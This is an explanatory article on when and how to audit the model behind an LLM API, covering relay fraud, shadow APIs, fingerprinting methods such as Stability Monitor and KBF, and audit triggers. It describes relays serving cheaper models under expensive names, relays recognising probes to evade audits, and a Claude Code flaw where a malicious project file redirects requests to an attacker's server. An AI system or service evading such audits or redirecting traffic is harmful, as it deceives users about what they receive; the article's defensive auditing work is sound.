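# When to audit the model behind an API: on a schedule, after a configuration change, or when several signals coincide

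## What a model audit tests and what a trigger decides

A large language model such as GPT or Claude usually runs on somebody else's computers. A program uses it through an API (application programming interface), sending a request over the internet to an endpoint, the network service that accepts requests for a model, and getting text back. The user pays for a named model, but nothing in the reply proves that the named model wrote it. The model behind an endpoint can also change while the user's settings stay the same.

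A model audit checks the model behind an API from outside. The user sends the endpoint a set of probes, which are requests meant only to test it, and compares the answers with answers from an earlier date or from a trusted source. Audits cost money and are sometimes wrong, so anyone who relies on them also needs a trigger, which is a rule for when to run one.

### One request, sent directly and through a relay

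Suppose a program asks Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's models, to summarise a contract. The base URL is the server's web address, so it determines which company receives the request. The API key is a secret string that identifies the customer to that company. The model name is just text inside the request, alongside the messages, the instructions and settings such as how random the output may be.

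When a request goes to Anthropic's own base address, Anthropic's server reads the model name, runs a model and returns an answer, along with a model name and a count of tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. The user can read all of this but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), any instructions the server adds, or the machinery that ran the model.

A relay is a third party that receives requests, forwards them to a model and returns the answers. To switch to one, a user only has to replace the value of one setting, ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, with the relay's address, as Qian explains in a footnote to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*.

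The relay can read the request because encryption protects each connection separately. The relay decrypts what arrives and sends it on over a second connection. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the operator can change the instructions, choose another model or edit the answer before returning it. The model name in the request therefore doesn't guarantee which model answers, and neither does the name in the reply, because the relay controls that field too. For the same requested model, one relay in the paper's tests returned a dated version name in 101 of 185 responses and the undated name in the rest.

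Relays pool many accounts and issue their own API keys, so the model's developer sees only the relay, according to Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026). Lenhard's *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026) describes two open-source programs, one-api and new-api, that forward the requests. The operator sets up "channels", each with a provider and a stock of upstream keys. For every request, the software takes a key from the stock, forwards the request, returns the answer and deducts the price from the customer's balance. Two identical requests a minute apart can therefore go through different accounts. Some relays also sort their customers' keys into groups with different routes and prices, so a new key can mean a new route even if the base address is the same.

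The relay trade is large. In eight days of scanning data, the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays that help users in China get round American companies' regional bans, and Markovic reports that the count later passed 80,000. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 25,400 GitHub stars and 1.25 million downloads for New-api. One operator told the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊 that opening a relay costs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (*这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？*, 2026).

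Not every relay is fraudulent. Lenhard notes that many companies run the same software to share their own accounts among staff, and Qian contrasts the grey market with aggregators such as OpenRouter, which have open agreements with the developers.

### What can change behind an endpoint, and why

A model swap is a change to the model, or to the setup that serves it, that the user wasn't told about. It can be deliberate or accidental. If the user has agreed that a relay may fall back on another model when the usual one is down, the fallback is not a swap.

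The bluntest substitution is a different model. In Qian's example, a user selects Claude Opus 4.7 and gets one of Anthropic's cheaper models, or a Chinese one such as GLM or Qwen, under the Opus label. A compressed copy of the right model is harder to notice. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run and often changes its answers only a little. Somebody may also have trained the model further, and Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that such undisclosed training can plant harmful behaviour.

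A hidden instruction changes the model's input without changing the model. Wu and colleagues sent the same question to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, by several routes. The official API reported 36 input tokens, and two of the relays reported 4,416 each. A long system prompt (standing instructions that the user never sees) would produce that difference, as would altered token accounting, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which it was.

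The serving system is everything around the model, including the software, any cap on answer length, the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers, and any cache that returns stored replies.

Any of these changes can also apply to only some of the requests, which makes it a partial substitution. Miao and colleagues write the case of a second model as a mixture. If a share π of the requests goes to the substitute, the answers follow the distribution

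P(relay) = (1 − π) · P(official) + π · P(substitute).

When π is 0.1, nine in ten answers are genuine, so an audit has to detect a difference that appears only in the remaining tenth. One relay sampled by Wu and colleagues charged official prices and matched the official GPT-6 Astra in a first round of questions. At the retest, 11 to 18 days later, its accuracy was about 25 percentage points below the official figure. Some of its answers to one question stated that Super Bowl LX had not yet taken place, while others were correct. That pattern fits a relay that sends part of its traffic to an older model, but it does not identify the model.

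The most obvious motive for swapping models is money. A relay operator told 中国新闻周刊 that customers ignore any relay that stays out of the price war, and that some rivals sell at 3% of the official price. One way to survive at such prices is to serve a cheaper model under an expensive model's name. China's Ministry of State Security warned on 8 June 2026 that some relays were doing this.

Other changes involve no fraud. Relays convert requests from one format to another and cache answers to save time, and the pools behind them move traffic when a provider flags an account. Developers also update their own models, and from outside an update can look the same as fraud. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found marked differences between the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT.

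### How common swaps are: "Real Money, Fake Models"

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on unofficial services. It examines "shadow APIs", relays that sell access to proprietary models in regions where the developer does not offer it, without documenting where the requests go.

The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 research conferences and found 92 projects that called language-model APIs, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the addresses of these shadow APIs, collected any new ones from the code, and repeated the search until they found no more. They ended with 17 services and 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues.

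They chose three of the 17 services to audit, based on popularity, public access and the range of models offered. (Qian's account wrongly has all 17 audited.) Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models on each service, for a total of 24 endpoints, and put the same questions to the official APIs. They also ran a fingerprint test, which sends a fixed set of queries and matches the answers against a database of known models.

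Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model, but at an unusually large distance from the official copy. On two of the services, the endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. One service charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but the answers looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three services.

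Those two headline figures are better read as separate findings, because the details don't support the conclusion that scores collapsed because the services replaced the models. The model sold as Gemini-2.5-flash matched that name on all three services. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut back, which would be a change to the serving set-up, not the model.

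The 45.83% is best taken as the share of endpoints that did not look like the model they claimed to serve. The share where the relay cheated is probably smaller. In four of the eleven mismatches, the fingerprint pointed to a model with a higher official price than the one on the label, for instance GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A relay that pays list prices saves nothing that way, so careless routing or an error of the fingerprint tool seems likelier.

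Later audits with other methods also found mismatches. Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They flagged 7 of the 10 that charged less than the official price and 2 of the 10 that matched or exceeded it. *KBF* (2026), a paper on another audit method, flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms in a field study. Nobody sampled the market at random, so these rates cannot be generalized to all relays, but they are high enough to give a relay user reason to check.

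Zhang and colleagues tested the endpoints during one bounded period, so they could not learn whether the models behind them had changed over time. An endpoint that passed in October 2025 may have failed in November, which is why the timing of an audit matters.

### Change audits and identity audits

An identity audit tests whether an endpoint behaves like a trusted copy of the model it claims to serve. The trusted answers, usually from the developer's own API, are the reference. Miao and colleagues put this in the form of a statistical test. Models answer with some randomness, so repeated requests with the same probe x give a spread of answers, P(· | x). The hypothesis under test is

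P(relay)(· | x) = P(reference)(· | x) for every probe x,

and the audit reports a mismatch when the answers make this too unlikely for at least one probe.

A change audit tests whether an endpoint still behaves as it did on an earlier date. The user stores a set of the endpoint's own answers as a baseline and later compares new answers with it. The mathematics is the same, with the baseline in place of the reference.

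A change audit and an identity audit can give different results. If a relay has served Qwen under the name of Claude from the first day, a change audit will pass every time because its baseline consists of Qwen's answers, while an identity audit has a chance of exposing the relay at once. If the relay is honest and the developer updates the official model, a change audit correctly reports a difference. An identity audit passes if the user has collected a fresh reference, but it would report a mismatch against last month's. For this reason, Wu and colleagues gathered new official answers on the same day as their retests.

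The choice of audit often depends on which copies of the model a user can access. Someone who buys directly from the developer has no copy more trustworthy than that one to compare it with, so they can only run a change audit. Many relay users are also limited to a change audit, because they went to a relay when they could not open an official account.

Neither audit identifies the cause of a change it detects. A hidden prompt or a different reasoning setting can shift the answers as much as a new model does, and Miao and colleagues say that a test of this kind cannot separate these causes. A pass is also inconclusive, as API Relay Audit's *What is an AI API relay or LLM proxy?*, a guide to an open-source audit tool, notes: "A clean-looking run is not a certificate." A relay may recognise the probes and send only those to the genuine model.

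### Power, false alarms and delay

Power is the probability that an audit detects a swap that is present. A false alarm is a report of a swap when there is none. Detection delay is the time between a swap and its detection.

Zhang and colleagues tested one audit method, model equality testing, on endpoints they had set up themselves, so they knew which model was running. The method missed 18.67% of model swaps and, 4.67% of the time, wrongly flagged an endpoint whose model had not been swapped.

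If a user runs this audit every Monday and the relay swaps the model on a Wednesday, the user has an 81% chance of finding out the next Monday, five days later. If that audit misses the swap, the delay is at least twelve days. In a year without a swap, 52 weekly audits would produce an average of about 2.4 false alarms (52 × 0.0467).

The example overstates the benefit of repeating the audit, because it treats each Monday's result as independent. A substitute that resembles the original closely enough to pass once will probably pass again. The audit's power also depends heavily on the share of questions the substitute answers. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced GPT-6 Astra with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Their test flagged the relay in every run when Luna answered all the questions, but in only 4% of runs when it answered a quarter of them.

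### The three triggers

A scheduled trigger starts an audit at fixed intervals. A configuration trigger starts one whenever the endpoint's base address or API key changes. A two-signal rule starts one only when at least two signals are abnormal in the same period. Signals are things visible in ordinary traffic, such as response time, answer length or refusal rate.

A trigger determines only when the user runs an audit, and the findings depend on the audit itself. In the Monday example, the five-day wait comes from the trigger and the 19% chance of a miss comes from the audit. Auditing daily would cut the wait to at most a day, but each audit would still have a 19% chance of a miss. A better audit would miss less often, but on a Wednesday the next one would still be five days away.

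The errors also have different consequences. If a trigger fires for no reason, the user pays for one unnecessary audit, but if the audit is wrong, the user may drop a relay that did nothing wrong.

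## The case for auditing on a schedule

A provider can replace a model without any change to the user's base address, API key or code. An audit triggered by configuration changes would then not run, and one that requires two signals would run only if the new model behaved unusually in two ways at once. The main argument for scheduled audits is that they run in either case.

### Changes that leave the user's settings alone

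In September 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced it was retiring its V4 Pro model. From noon Beijing time on the 14th, it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. As The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) points out, this moved customers to another model even though they hadn't changed any code.

Together AI, which hosts models developed elsewhere, has a policy of giving three days' notice and then redirecting the old model name to what it considers an upgrade (*Deprecations*). One redirect sends requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, with the note "Same lineage, upgraded version". Chauvin calls the second model "entirely different" in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues were testing that endpoint once a day when the redirect took effect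 on 29 January, and their test detected it (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

Both companies announced these changes, so customers who read the notices didn't need an audit to learn about them. A relay's customers may never see such a notice, because the host deals with the relay, not with them.

Sometimes the provider doesn't know that its service has changed. On 5 August 2025, a bug at Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and two more bugs followed later that month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that the first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, so the company didn't open an investigation until late August. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

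That history gives only limited support to scheduled testing, because Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the problem. An outside audit in mid-August would probably have missed the first bug too, because the bug then affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, or roughly six probes in an audit of 800.

The audit also has to go through the same product as the real work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, made in March and April 2026, that worsened the company's coding tool, Claude Code, but did not affect the API. Even daily audits of the API would not have detected the decline in Claude Code.

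### How Stability Monitor works

Stability Monitor is a change audit designed to run on a schedule, usually every few hours. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Project VAIL, presented it in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Project VAIL publishes the monitor's results for many endpoints online.

The system first takes a fingerprint, which is a sample of the endpoint's answers to a fixed set of prompts. It sends each prompt many times, 800 requests in total, and turns only the first token of each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that can be compared with other vectors. Since the rest of the answer isn't used, the user can usually cap answers at about ten tokens. A fingerprint typically takes less than ten minutes, although strict rate limits can make it take several hours.

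The first fingerprint becomes the baseline. To compare a later one with it, the system calculates an energy distance for each prompt. Let X and X′ be two answers from the baseline, and Y and Y′ two answers from the new fingerprint. The energy distance is

2 · E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two vectors and E is the average over many pairs. The first term measures how far apart the old and new answers are. The other two subtract the variation within each set, because a model that answers with some randomness differs from itself as well. If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel and the energy distance is zero.

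Small shifts in behaviour produce very small values of the measure. Suppose a prompt produces only "Yes" or "No", and the vectors for these two tokens are a distance of 1 apart. If the share of "Yes" answers moves from a to b, the formula reduces to 2(a − b)². A move from 50% to 90% gives 0.32, while a move from 50% to 55% gives only 0.005.

The system adds up the energy distances of all the prompts. Even if the model hasn't changed, the total will rarely be exactly zero, because both fingerprints are samples, so the system uses a permutation test to estimate how large a total chance alone would produce. For each prompt, it pools the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the distance. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a total at least as large as the real one. If 5 shuffles out of 1,000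 do, the p-value is 0.005, which is fairly strong evidence of a change.

A single low p-value can be due to chance, so Stability Monitor compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline and combines the evidence from the whole series. It uses e-values, statistics whose average is at most 1 as long as nothing has changed, which allow frequent checks without false alarms accumulating. When the combined evidence passes a preset threshold, the system records a change event. The latest fingerprint then becomes the new baseline, and the process starts again.

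### What Stability Monitor detected

Leshin and colleagues first tried the system on models they ran themselves. They took a fingerprint every hour, made one change to the model or its settings, and let the monitor keep running.

They tested five types of change. They replaced a Qwen model with a Llama model, replaced Qwen2.5-0.5B with the newer Qwen3-0.6B, served the same model with different software, compressed Qwen2.5-14B from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and lowered the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 0.7 to 0.6. The monitor detected the first four at the next fingerprint but took 18 fingerprints to detect the temperature change. It recorded one change event for each intervention and no false alarms.

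The delay in detecting the temperature change depends heavily on the schedule, because the evidence grows with each fingerprint. Collecting 18 fingerprints takes 18 hours at the experiment's hourly rate, three days at one every four hours, and 18 weeks at one a week. A user who audits weekly can expect to catch a new model family quickly, but may need four months to notice a change as subtle as this one.

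The published examples were easy tests because the models were small and each change applied to every request. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a partial substitution. A commercial host may also spread its requests over different machines, which makes the answers vary even when nothing has been changed.

In November 2025 the monitor tracked Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, at several companies that served it. It recorded no change events at Moonshot's own endpoint, but nearly every fingerprint at DeepInfra, another host, triggered one.

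Varying hardware or software seems a much likelier explanation than DeepInfra replacing the model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such variation makes it hard to distinguish a change from an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable. A user can learn little about model swaps from scheduled change audits of such an endpoint, because the audits nearly always detect a change. Moonshot's result suggests that the model wasn't the cause, so a user who needs stable behaviour could move to another host.

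In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at a third host, Parasail. The Parasail team confirmed that it had switched to a different hardware provider after a machine failed. This is good evidence for auditing on a schedule, because the monitor detected a change that no user had caused.

### What a shorter interval buys

Suppose a user runs an audit every T days, and each audit has power p (unrelated to the p-value above). The swap begins at a random moment and lasts until the user finds it.

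The next audit is on average T/2 days away. Each audit that misses the swap adds another T days, and the average number of misses before the first success is (1 − p)/p. The average detection delay is therefore

T/2 + T(1 − p)/p.

A weekly audit with a power of 0.8 detects a change after an average of 3.5 + 7 × 0.25 = 5.25 days. A weekly audit with perfect power would still take 3.5 days on average, because the user has to wait for the next scheduled run. Running the original audit every day would cut the average to 0.75 days, so for this user the interval matters much more than the power.

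Some swaps end on their own. If a swap lasts D days and D is shorter than T, the chance that an audit falls within it is D/T, and the chance that the audit also detects it is

pD/T.

If a swap lasts two days, the same weekly audit, with its 80% detection rate, would have a 0.8 × 2/7, or about 23%, chance of catching it. With daily audits, two would fall within the swap, and the chance of at least one detection would be 1 − 0.2², or 96%.

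Faults this short do occur. For about three days, from 25 to 28 August 2025, a bug at Anthropic corrupted some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. A weekly audit with a power of 0.8 would have had a 34% chance of catching it, and a power of 0.8 is generous for a fault that appeared only occasionally.

The formula for the average delay, like the earlier Monday example, treats each audit's result as independent. But a power of 0.8 could instead mean that the audit always detects four out of five swaps and never detects the fifth. Users would then find those four after 3.5 days on average, and auditing more often would not help them find the fifth. A system that combines evidence can detect a change sooner than the formula predicts, because many weak results can add up to a detection, as they did for the temperature change.

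### Whether users can afford it

The usual objection to scheduled audits is that users pay for every audit, but most find nothing. The standard example is DailyBench, a project by Jacob Phillips that tested five models four times a day on a version of HELM Lite, a collection of benchmark questions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

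DailyBench ran 20 tests a day at an average of 25 cents each, which comes to $5 a day, or $1,825 a year. That is a lot for a volunteer but little for a company whose product depends on the model. One such test a week on a single model would cost $13 a year.

Statistical audits can be cheaper still. One comparison by model equality testing costs about 33 cents on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, based on the token counts and prices that Chauvin and colleagues give. Half of that pays for the baseline, which the user can reuse, so a year of weekly audits costs about $8.50. A full audit every hour would cost about $1,400 a year.

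A rough estimate for Stability Monitor is similar. If each of the 800 requests uses 20 tokens of input and 10 of output, a fingerprint costs about 14 cents at the same prices. A weekly fingerprint would then cost about $7.50 a year, and one every four hours would cost about $315.

Reasoning models, which produce a lot of text before they answer, can be far more expensive to audit. Leshin and colleagues found that some models return an empty answer if the output cap is too low, so the user may have to pay for the reasoning just to see the first token of the answer. At 500 output tokens per request, the yearly cost rises to about $250 for weekly fingerprints and more than $10,000 for fingerprints every four hours. Tests that need only one token of output are much cheaper, but they don't work on every endpoint.

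Users with a fixed budget can also choose between a few large audits and many small ones. For example, a user could replace the weekly audit, which has a power of 0.8, with two audits a week, each half the size. If the smaller audit has a power of 0.6, the average delay falls from 5.25 days to 4.1, and the chance of catching a two-day swap rises from 23% to 34%. If its power is only 0.4, the average delay rises to 7 days and the chance stays at 23%. For lasting swaps, the two schedules have the same average delay when the smaller audit has a power of 0.5.

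Some public monitors schedule both fuller tests and short probes. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*, as of November 2026, lists a set of coding tests that runs every four hours and short probes for sharp drops that run every hour. Cheaper tests are less sensitive. LLM Weather's *About & Methodology* describes the monitor's prompts as deliberately easy, so they catch large failures but may miss a subtler decline in harder reasoning.

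Cost is therefore a good argument against running a large benchmark on an expensive model every hour, but a weak one against a weekly audit.

### Slow drift and the choice of baseline

Scheduled audits can also miss a gradual change if each one compares results only with those of the previous audit. Suppose a relay moves another 5% of its requests to a cheaper model every week, and a weekly audit reliably detects a difference once it affects 30% of requests. An audit against the original baseline detects the change in week 6. If the audit instead compares each week with the week before, the difference is always 5%, so it never raises an alarm, even though the cheaper model answers every request after 20 weeks.

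The second audit constantly renews its baseline, so slow drift becomes part of it. The log-probability monitor that Chauvin and colleagues ran on commercial endpoints works this way. It takes one sample an hour and compares two neighbouring blocks of 24 samples, in effect one day with the next. It reports a change only if the difference is far above the endpoint's usual variation. This is a sensible way to find sudden changes on noisy endpoints and estimate when they happened, but it could miss a gradual substitution.

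Stability Monitor keeps its baseline until it detects a change, so drift can build up relative to that baseline. However, none of the five controlled changes was gradual, so its performance on drift is unknown. Once it detects a swap, it takes the substitute's answers as the new baseline and later audits pass, so there may not be a second alarm if nobody acts on the first.

Users can avoid most of this by storing the original baseline and comparing each new set of answers with both the original and the latest one. This takes more calculation but no extra requests. The comparison with the original will keep failing after any lasting change, including a legitimate update, so a person rather than the software should decide when to retire the original baseline.

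### Fixed or random times

An audit at the same time every week is easy to organise, but it only tests the endpoint at that time. Suppose a relay switches to a cheaper model from six in the evening until midnight, when demand is high. An audit every Monday at nine in the morning will never detect the switch, no matter how powerful the audit is or how long the practice continues. Chauvin and colleagues mention that providers might use lighter models at peak times, but give no evidence that any particular provider does. Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand or time of day.

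A model's performance can vary with the time of day and the day of the week. *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation in its performance. The experiment doesn't establish the cause or show that OpenAI swapped the model.

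Auditing at random times solves the problem of the evening swap but makes the average delay longer. If audits come completely at random, once a week on average, some gaps are much longer than a week. A swap is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one, so the average wait for the next audit is a full week, compared with half a week on a fixed weekly schedule. A compromise is to run one audit at a random time in each calendar week.

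The table compares the options for an audit with a power of 0.8, assuming that each audit is short and that its result doesn't depend on earlier results.

| Timing | Average delay for a lasting swap | Chance of catching one two-day swap | Chance of catching the evening swap within 12 weeks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every Monday at 09:00 | 5.25 days | 23% | 0% |
| One random moment in each week | 5.7 days | 23% | 93% |
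| Completely random, once a week on average | 8.75 days | 20% | 91% |

Auditing at one random time each week is the best choice for most users. It adds about half a day to the average delay and removes the blind spot. It also prevents a relay from serving the advertised model only at the expected hour, although a relay that can recognise the probes can still evade the audit whenever they arrive.

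If audits run at random times, the user should collect the baseline at different hours over at least a week. Otherwise, ordinary weekly variation could look like a model swap, for example if the user recorded the baseline on a Monday morning and the audit runs on a Saturday night.

Spreading the audit's own probes over the week is less attractive than sending them in a short burst. With 800 probes, the audit would send one about every 13 minutes, and a two-day swap would affect only 29% of the answers, making it hard to detect for the same reason as a partial substitution. A short burst is less likely to coincide with the swap, but if it does, every answer comes from the substitute.

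## The case for auditing when the address or key changes

A weekly audit can take days to find a swap even when the user knows when the risk began. Suppose a company moves to a new relay that serves a cheaper model from the first request. The weekly audit in the previous section would find this after 5.25 days on average. With a configuration trigger, the move prompts an audit, and the company can hold back its real work, such as customers' contracts, until it has the result. If the audit detects the swap, none of that work goes to the cheaper model.

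A new base address often means a new operator with its own suppliers, so a mismatch is more likely than at a routine scheduled audit, and an alarm is more likely to be correct. In the field studies described earlier, between 25% and 46% of relay endpoints failed an identity audit. If the lower figure is a rough guide to new endpoints, and the audit has the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for model equality testing (an 81% chance of detecting a swap and a 4.67% chance of a false alarm), then 250 of 1,000 newly adopted endpoints would serve the wrong model. The audit would flag 203 of them, along with 35 of the 750 genuine endpoints, so 85% of its alarms would be correct.

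Suppose the same audit runs on 1,000 endpoints whose address and key have stayed the same, and the model behind 1% of them has changed since the last test. The audit would catch 8 of the 10 swaps and also flag 46 endpoints whose model had not changed, so only 15% of its alarms would be correct.

### Why a new key can mean a new supplier

Some relays sort their routes into groups and let the customer choose a group for each key. At one such relay, APIYI, the group determines the available models, the price and the upstream route of every call. *What Is a Group*, a guide from another relay, MoleAPI, lists a "default" group at the standard price, a "discount" group at 0.8 times that price and a "relay" group at 0.3 times. It warns that the same model sometimes behaves differently in different groups and advises customers to run real tests in the target group before going live, which amounts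 to an audit triggered by a configuration change.

Many relays run on New API. According to its *Group Management* documentation, administrators can assign both keys and upstream channels to groups, and customers can reach only the channels in their own group. If a key's group is "auto", the software picks an available group in order of priority, so the route can change while the key stays the same.

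*KBF* provides some evidence that price tiers matter. It audited seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. For Opus, the audit flagged the cheap tier on five platforms and the expensive tier on one. For Sonnet, it flagged the cheap tier on two and the expensive tier on one. The paper doesn't explain how customers select a tier, but on relays like MoleAPI the key determines it. Someone who replaces an expired key and picks a cheaper group could therefore get a different supplier at the same address.

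Inside a company, the key can also determine which model answers a request. LiteLLM is a program that many organisations run as a gateway between their staff and several model providers. An example in LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* creates a key that sends every request for GPT-6 Luna to "my-free-tier", a group of servers running Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Bifrost, another gateway, can map one model name to different models for different keys, without any change to the application. This isn't a swap if the administrator has told the users, but a developer who gets a key from another department may not know about it.

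### Addresses that change without the user's knowledge

A file or an environment variable (a setting that a program inherits from the system that starts it) can change the address without the user's knowledge. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed how attackers could exploit project files in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In one of the flaws, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), a settings file in a malicious project could set the variable ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL to the address of the attacker's server. When the user opened the project, Claude Code sent requests to that server before asking whether the user trusted the project.

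Anthropic acknowledged in an advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2026) that those requests could leak the user's API key. It fixed the flaw in January 2026. Backslash Security points out that the attacker's server can reply like the real API, and that the tool's output doesn't show which address received the request.

These reports concern stolen keys, and none describes a model swap. But whoever controls the server that answers can also choose the model, so the same method would work for a swap. A check that relies on users to report their own changes would miss it, because the user hasn't knowingly changed anything.

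The case also shows that an audit is sometimes the wrong first step. Every probe carries the API key, so auditing an attacker's server would give the attacker the key. If the address is not on an approved list, the program should stop before it sends anything.

### How the configuration check works

The check needs a record of the base address, key identifier, model name and route that passed the last audit. For a relay, the route means the key's group and any fallback groups. The program combines these into a text and computes its hash, a short code that is always the same for the same text and almost certainly different if anything in the text changes.

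The record should not contain the key itself, because anyone who read the file could use it. A hash of the key is enough to recognise it later. LiteLLM's spending logs, for example, store a SHA-256 hash in place of each key. It also helps to keep the other three items in readable form, because the combined hash shows that something changed but not what.

Each time the program starts, it determines which address and key it will use, after all files and environment variables have taken effect, and recomputes the hash. If the hash matches the record, the program begins work. If it doesn't, the program holds its traffic, runs an audit and waits for the result. If the audit passes, the program stores the new hash and collects a new baseline from the endpoint. A program that runs for months without restarting should repeat the check whenever it reloads its settings, and a company with many servers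 should share one record so that a single change doesn't start dozens of audits.

Holding traffic back from the new endpoint is easiest if the old one still works, because it can handle requests during the audit. If the old one has failed, users have to either wait or risk using the new endpoint before it has been audited. The wait should be short, since Stability Monitor's 800 requests usually take less than ten minutes and the audits described below need fewer requests.

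The route is the hardest item to record, because customers can edit a key's group without changing the key. Some relays let a program look up part of this information. New API, for example, has a call that lists the groups open to a customer, with each group's price multiplier and description. The call doesn't reveal the actual supplier, so the record is limited to what the relay discloses.

An audit with a test key can also mislead, because testing a key in the "default" group doesn't show what a production key in the "discount" group receives. API Relay Audit's *How to audit a Claude API relay safely* recommends a key with a limited budget, which is sensible when the user doesn't yet trust the relay, but that key needs the same group and fallbacks as the production key.

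### Routine key rotation

Many organisations replace their keys regularly so that a stolen key soon stops working. LiteLLM can do this automatically, for example every 30 days, which would trigger an audit about twelve times a year. Most of these changes should have no effect on the model. Ignoring them all would still be a mistake, because the same LiteLLM command that replaces a key can also change the key's list of permitted models.

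The old baseline is still useful only after a key rotation, because the new key should lead to the same deployment. A short change audit is therefore enough if the address, model name and group are unchanged. LiteLLM can keep the old key valid for a grace period, such as 48 hours, so the user can send the same probes with both keys in the same hour. If the answers differ clearly and consistently, the key is the most likely reason, since the address, model name and time are the same.

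The table gives a reasonable response to each kind of change.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Address that nobody has approved | Send nothing until a person has checked it |
| New approved address | Identity audit |
| New key in a different group, or with different fallbacks | Identity audit |
| New key, everything else unchanged | Short change audit against the old baseline |
| New model name | Identity audit with a reference for the new model |

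### Why the old baseline is not enough

After a user moves to a new address, the old baseline describes another operator's deployment. Suppose the user leaves a relay that has been serving Qwen as Claude and joins one that serves the real Claude. A change audit would show a large difference, and a user who took that as a warning would go back to the relay serving Qwen.

An old baseline is more useful if the old endpoint passed an identity audit, because its answers can then serve as a reference. But a new relay that serves the claimed model may still use different hardware or add a short instruction, and a sensitive change audit would flag either one. A move to a new endpoint therefore calls for an identity audit that tolerates harmless differences.

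*KBF* argues that relays change suppliers too often for their own history to represent the claimed model. The check still records a new baseline after each pass, but uses it only for later change audits.

### KBF: questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF) uses questions that a model can only just answer correctly, or that it gets wrong in the same way every time. One question is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, an industrial chemical, which GPT-5.4 reliably gives as 126 °C. The answer doesn't have to be true, because the audit only tests whether the endpoint agrees with the reference.

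Common facts make poor probes because most models answer them correctly. In an experiment with four models, the other models matched the reference model's answers on 78% to 96% of common facts. Very obscure facts also make poor probes because the reference model repeated its own answer only 39% to 45% of the time. On the facts in between, the reference model repeated its answer 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models matched it 44% to 79% of the time.

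The method has three stages. First, the official model proposes facts in 15 fields, such as chemistry and astronomy, and answers each question several times. KBF keeps the questions with stable answers and usually drops those that a small, cheap model answers the same way. Second, it puts the remaining questions to the official model again and counts how often the model disagrees with its own stored answers. From this it calculates p₀, a cautious upper limit (99% confidence) on the normal rate of disagreement. Third, it puts the questions to the relay. If k of the n usable answers disagree with the reference, KBF calculates

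P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀),

which is the probability of at least k disagreements if the relay disagrees no more often than p₀. It flags the endpoint when this is below 5%.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, KBF had 224 questions, and the official model's own answers differed between runs on about 3 of them (1.3%). This puts the upper limit p₀ at about 4.4%, and KBF flags a relay if 16 or more of its answers differ from the official model's. One relay in the field study differed on about 30 questions (13.4%) and failed.

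In tests of every pairing of 16 models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price class. It rejected none of the 16 controls, in which the endpoint served the claimed model. A repeat of the controls in September 2026, with 28 newly built sets of questions, also produced no false alarms. With none in 44 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 6.6%, so a user whose audit flags a substitution should run a second one with fresh questions before accusing anyone.

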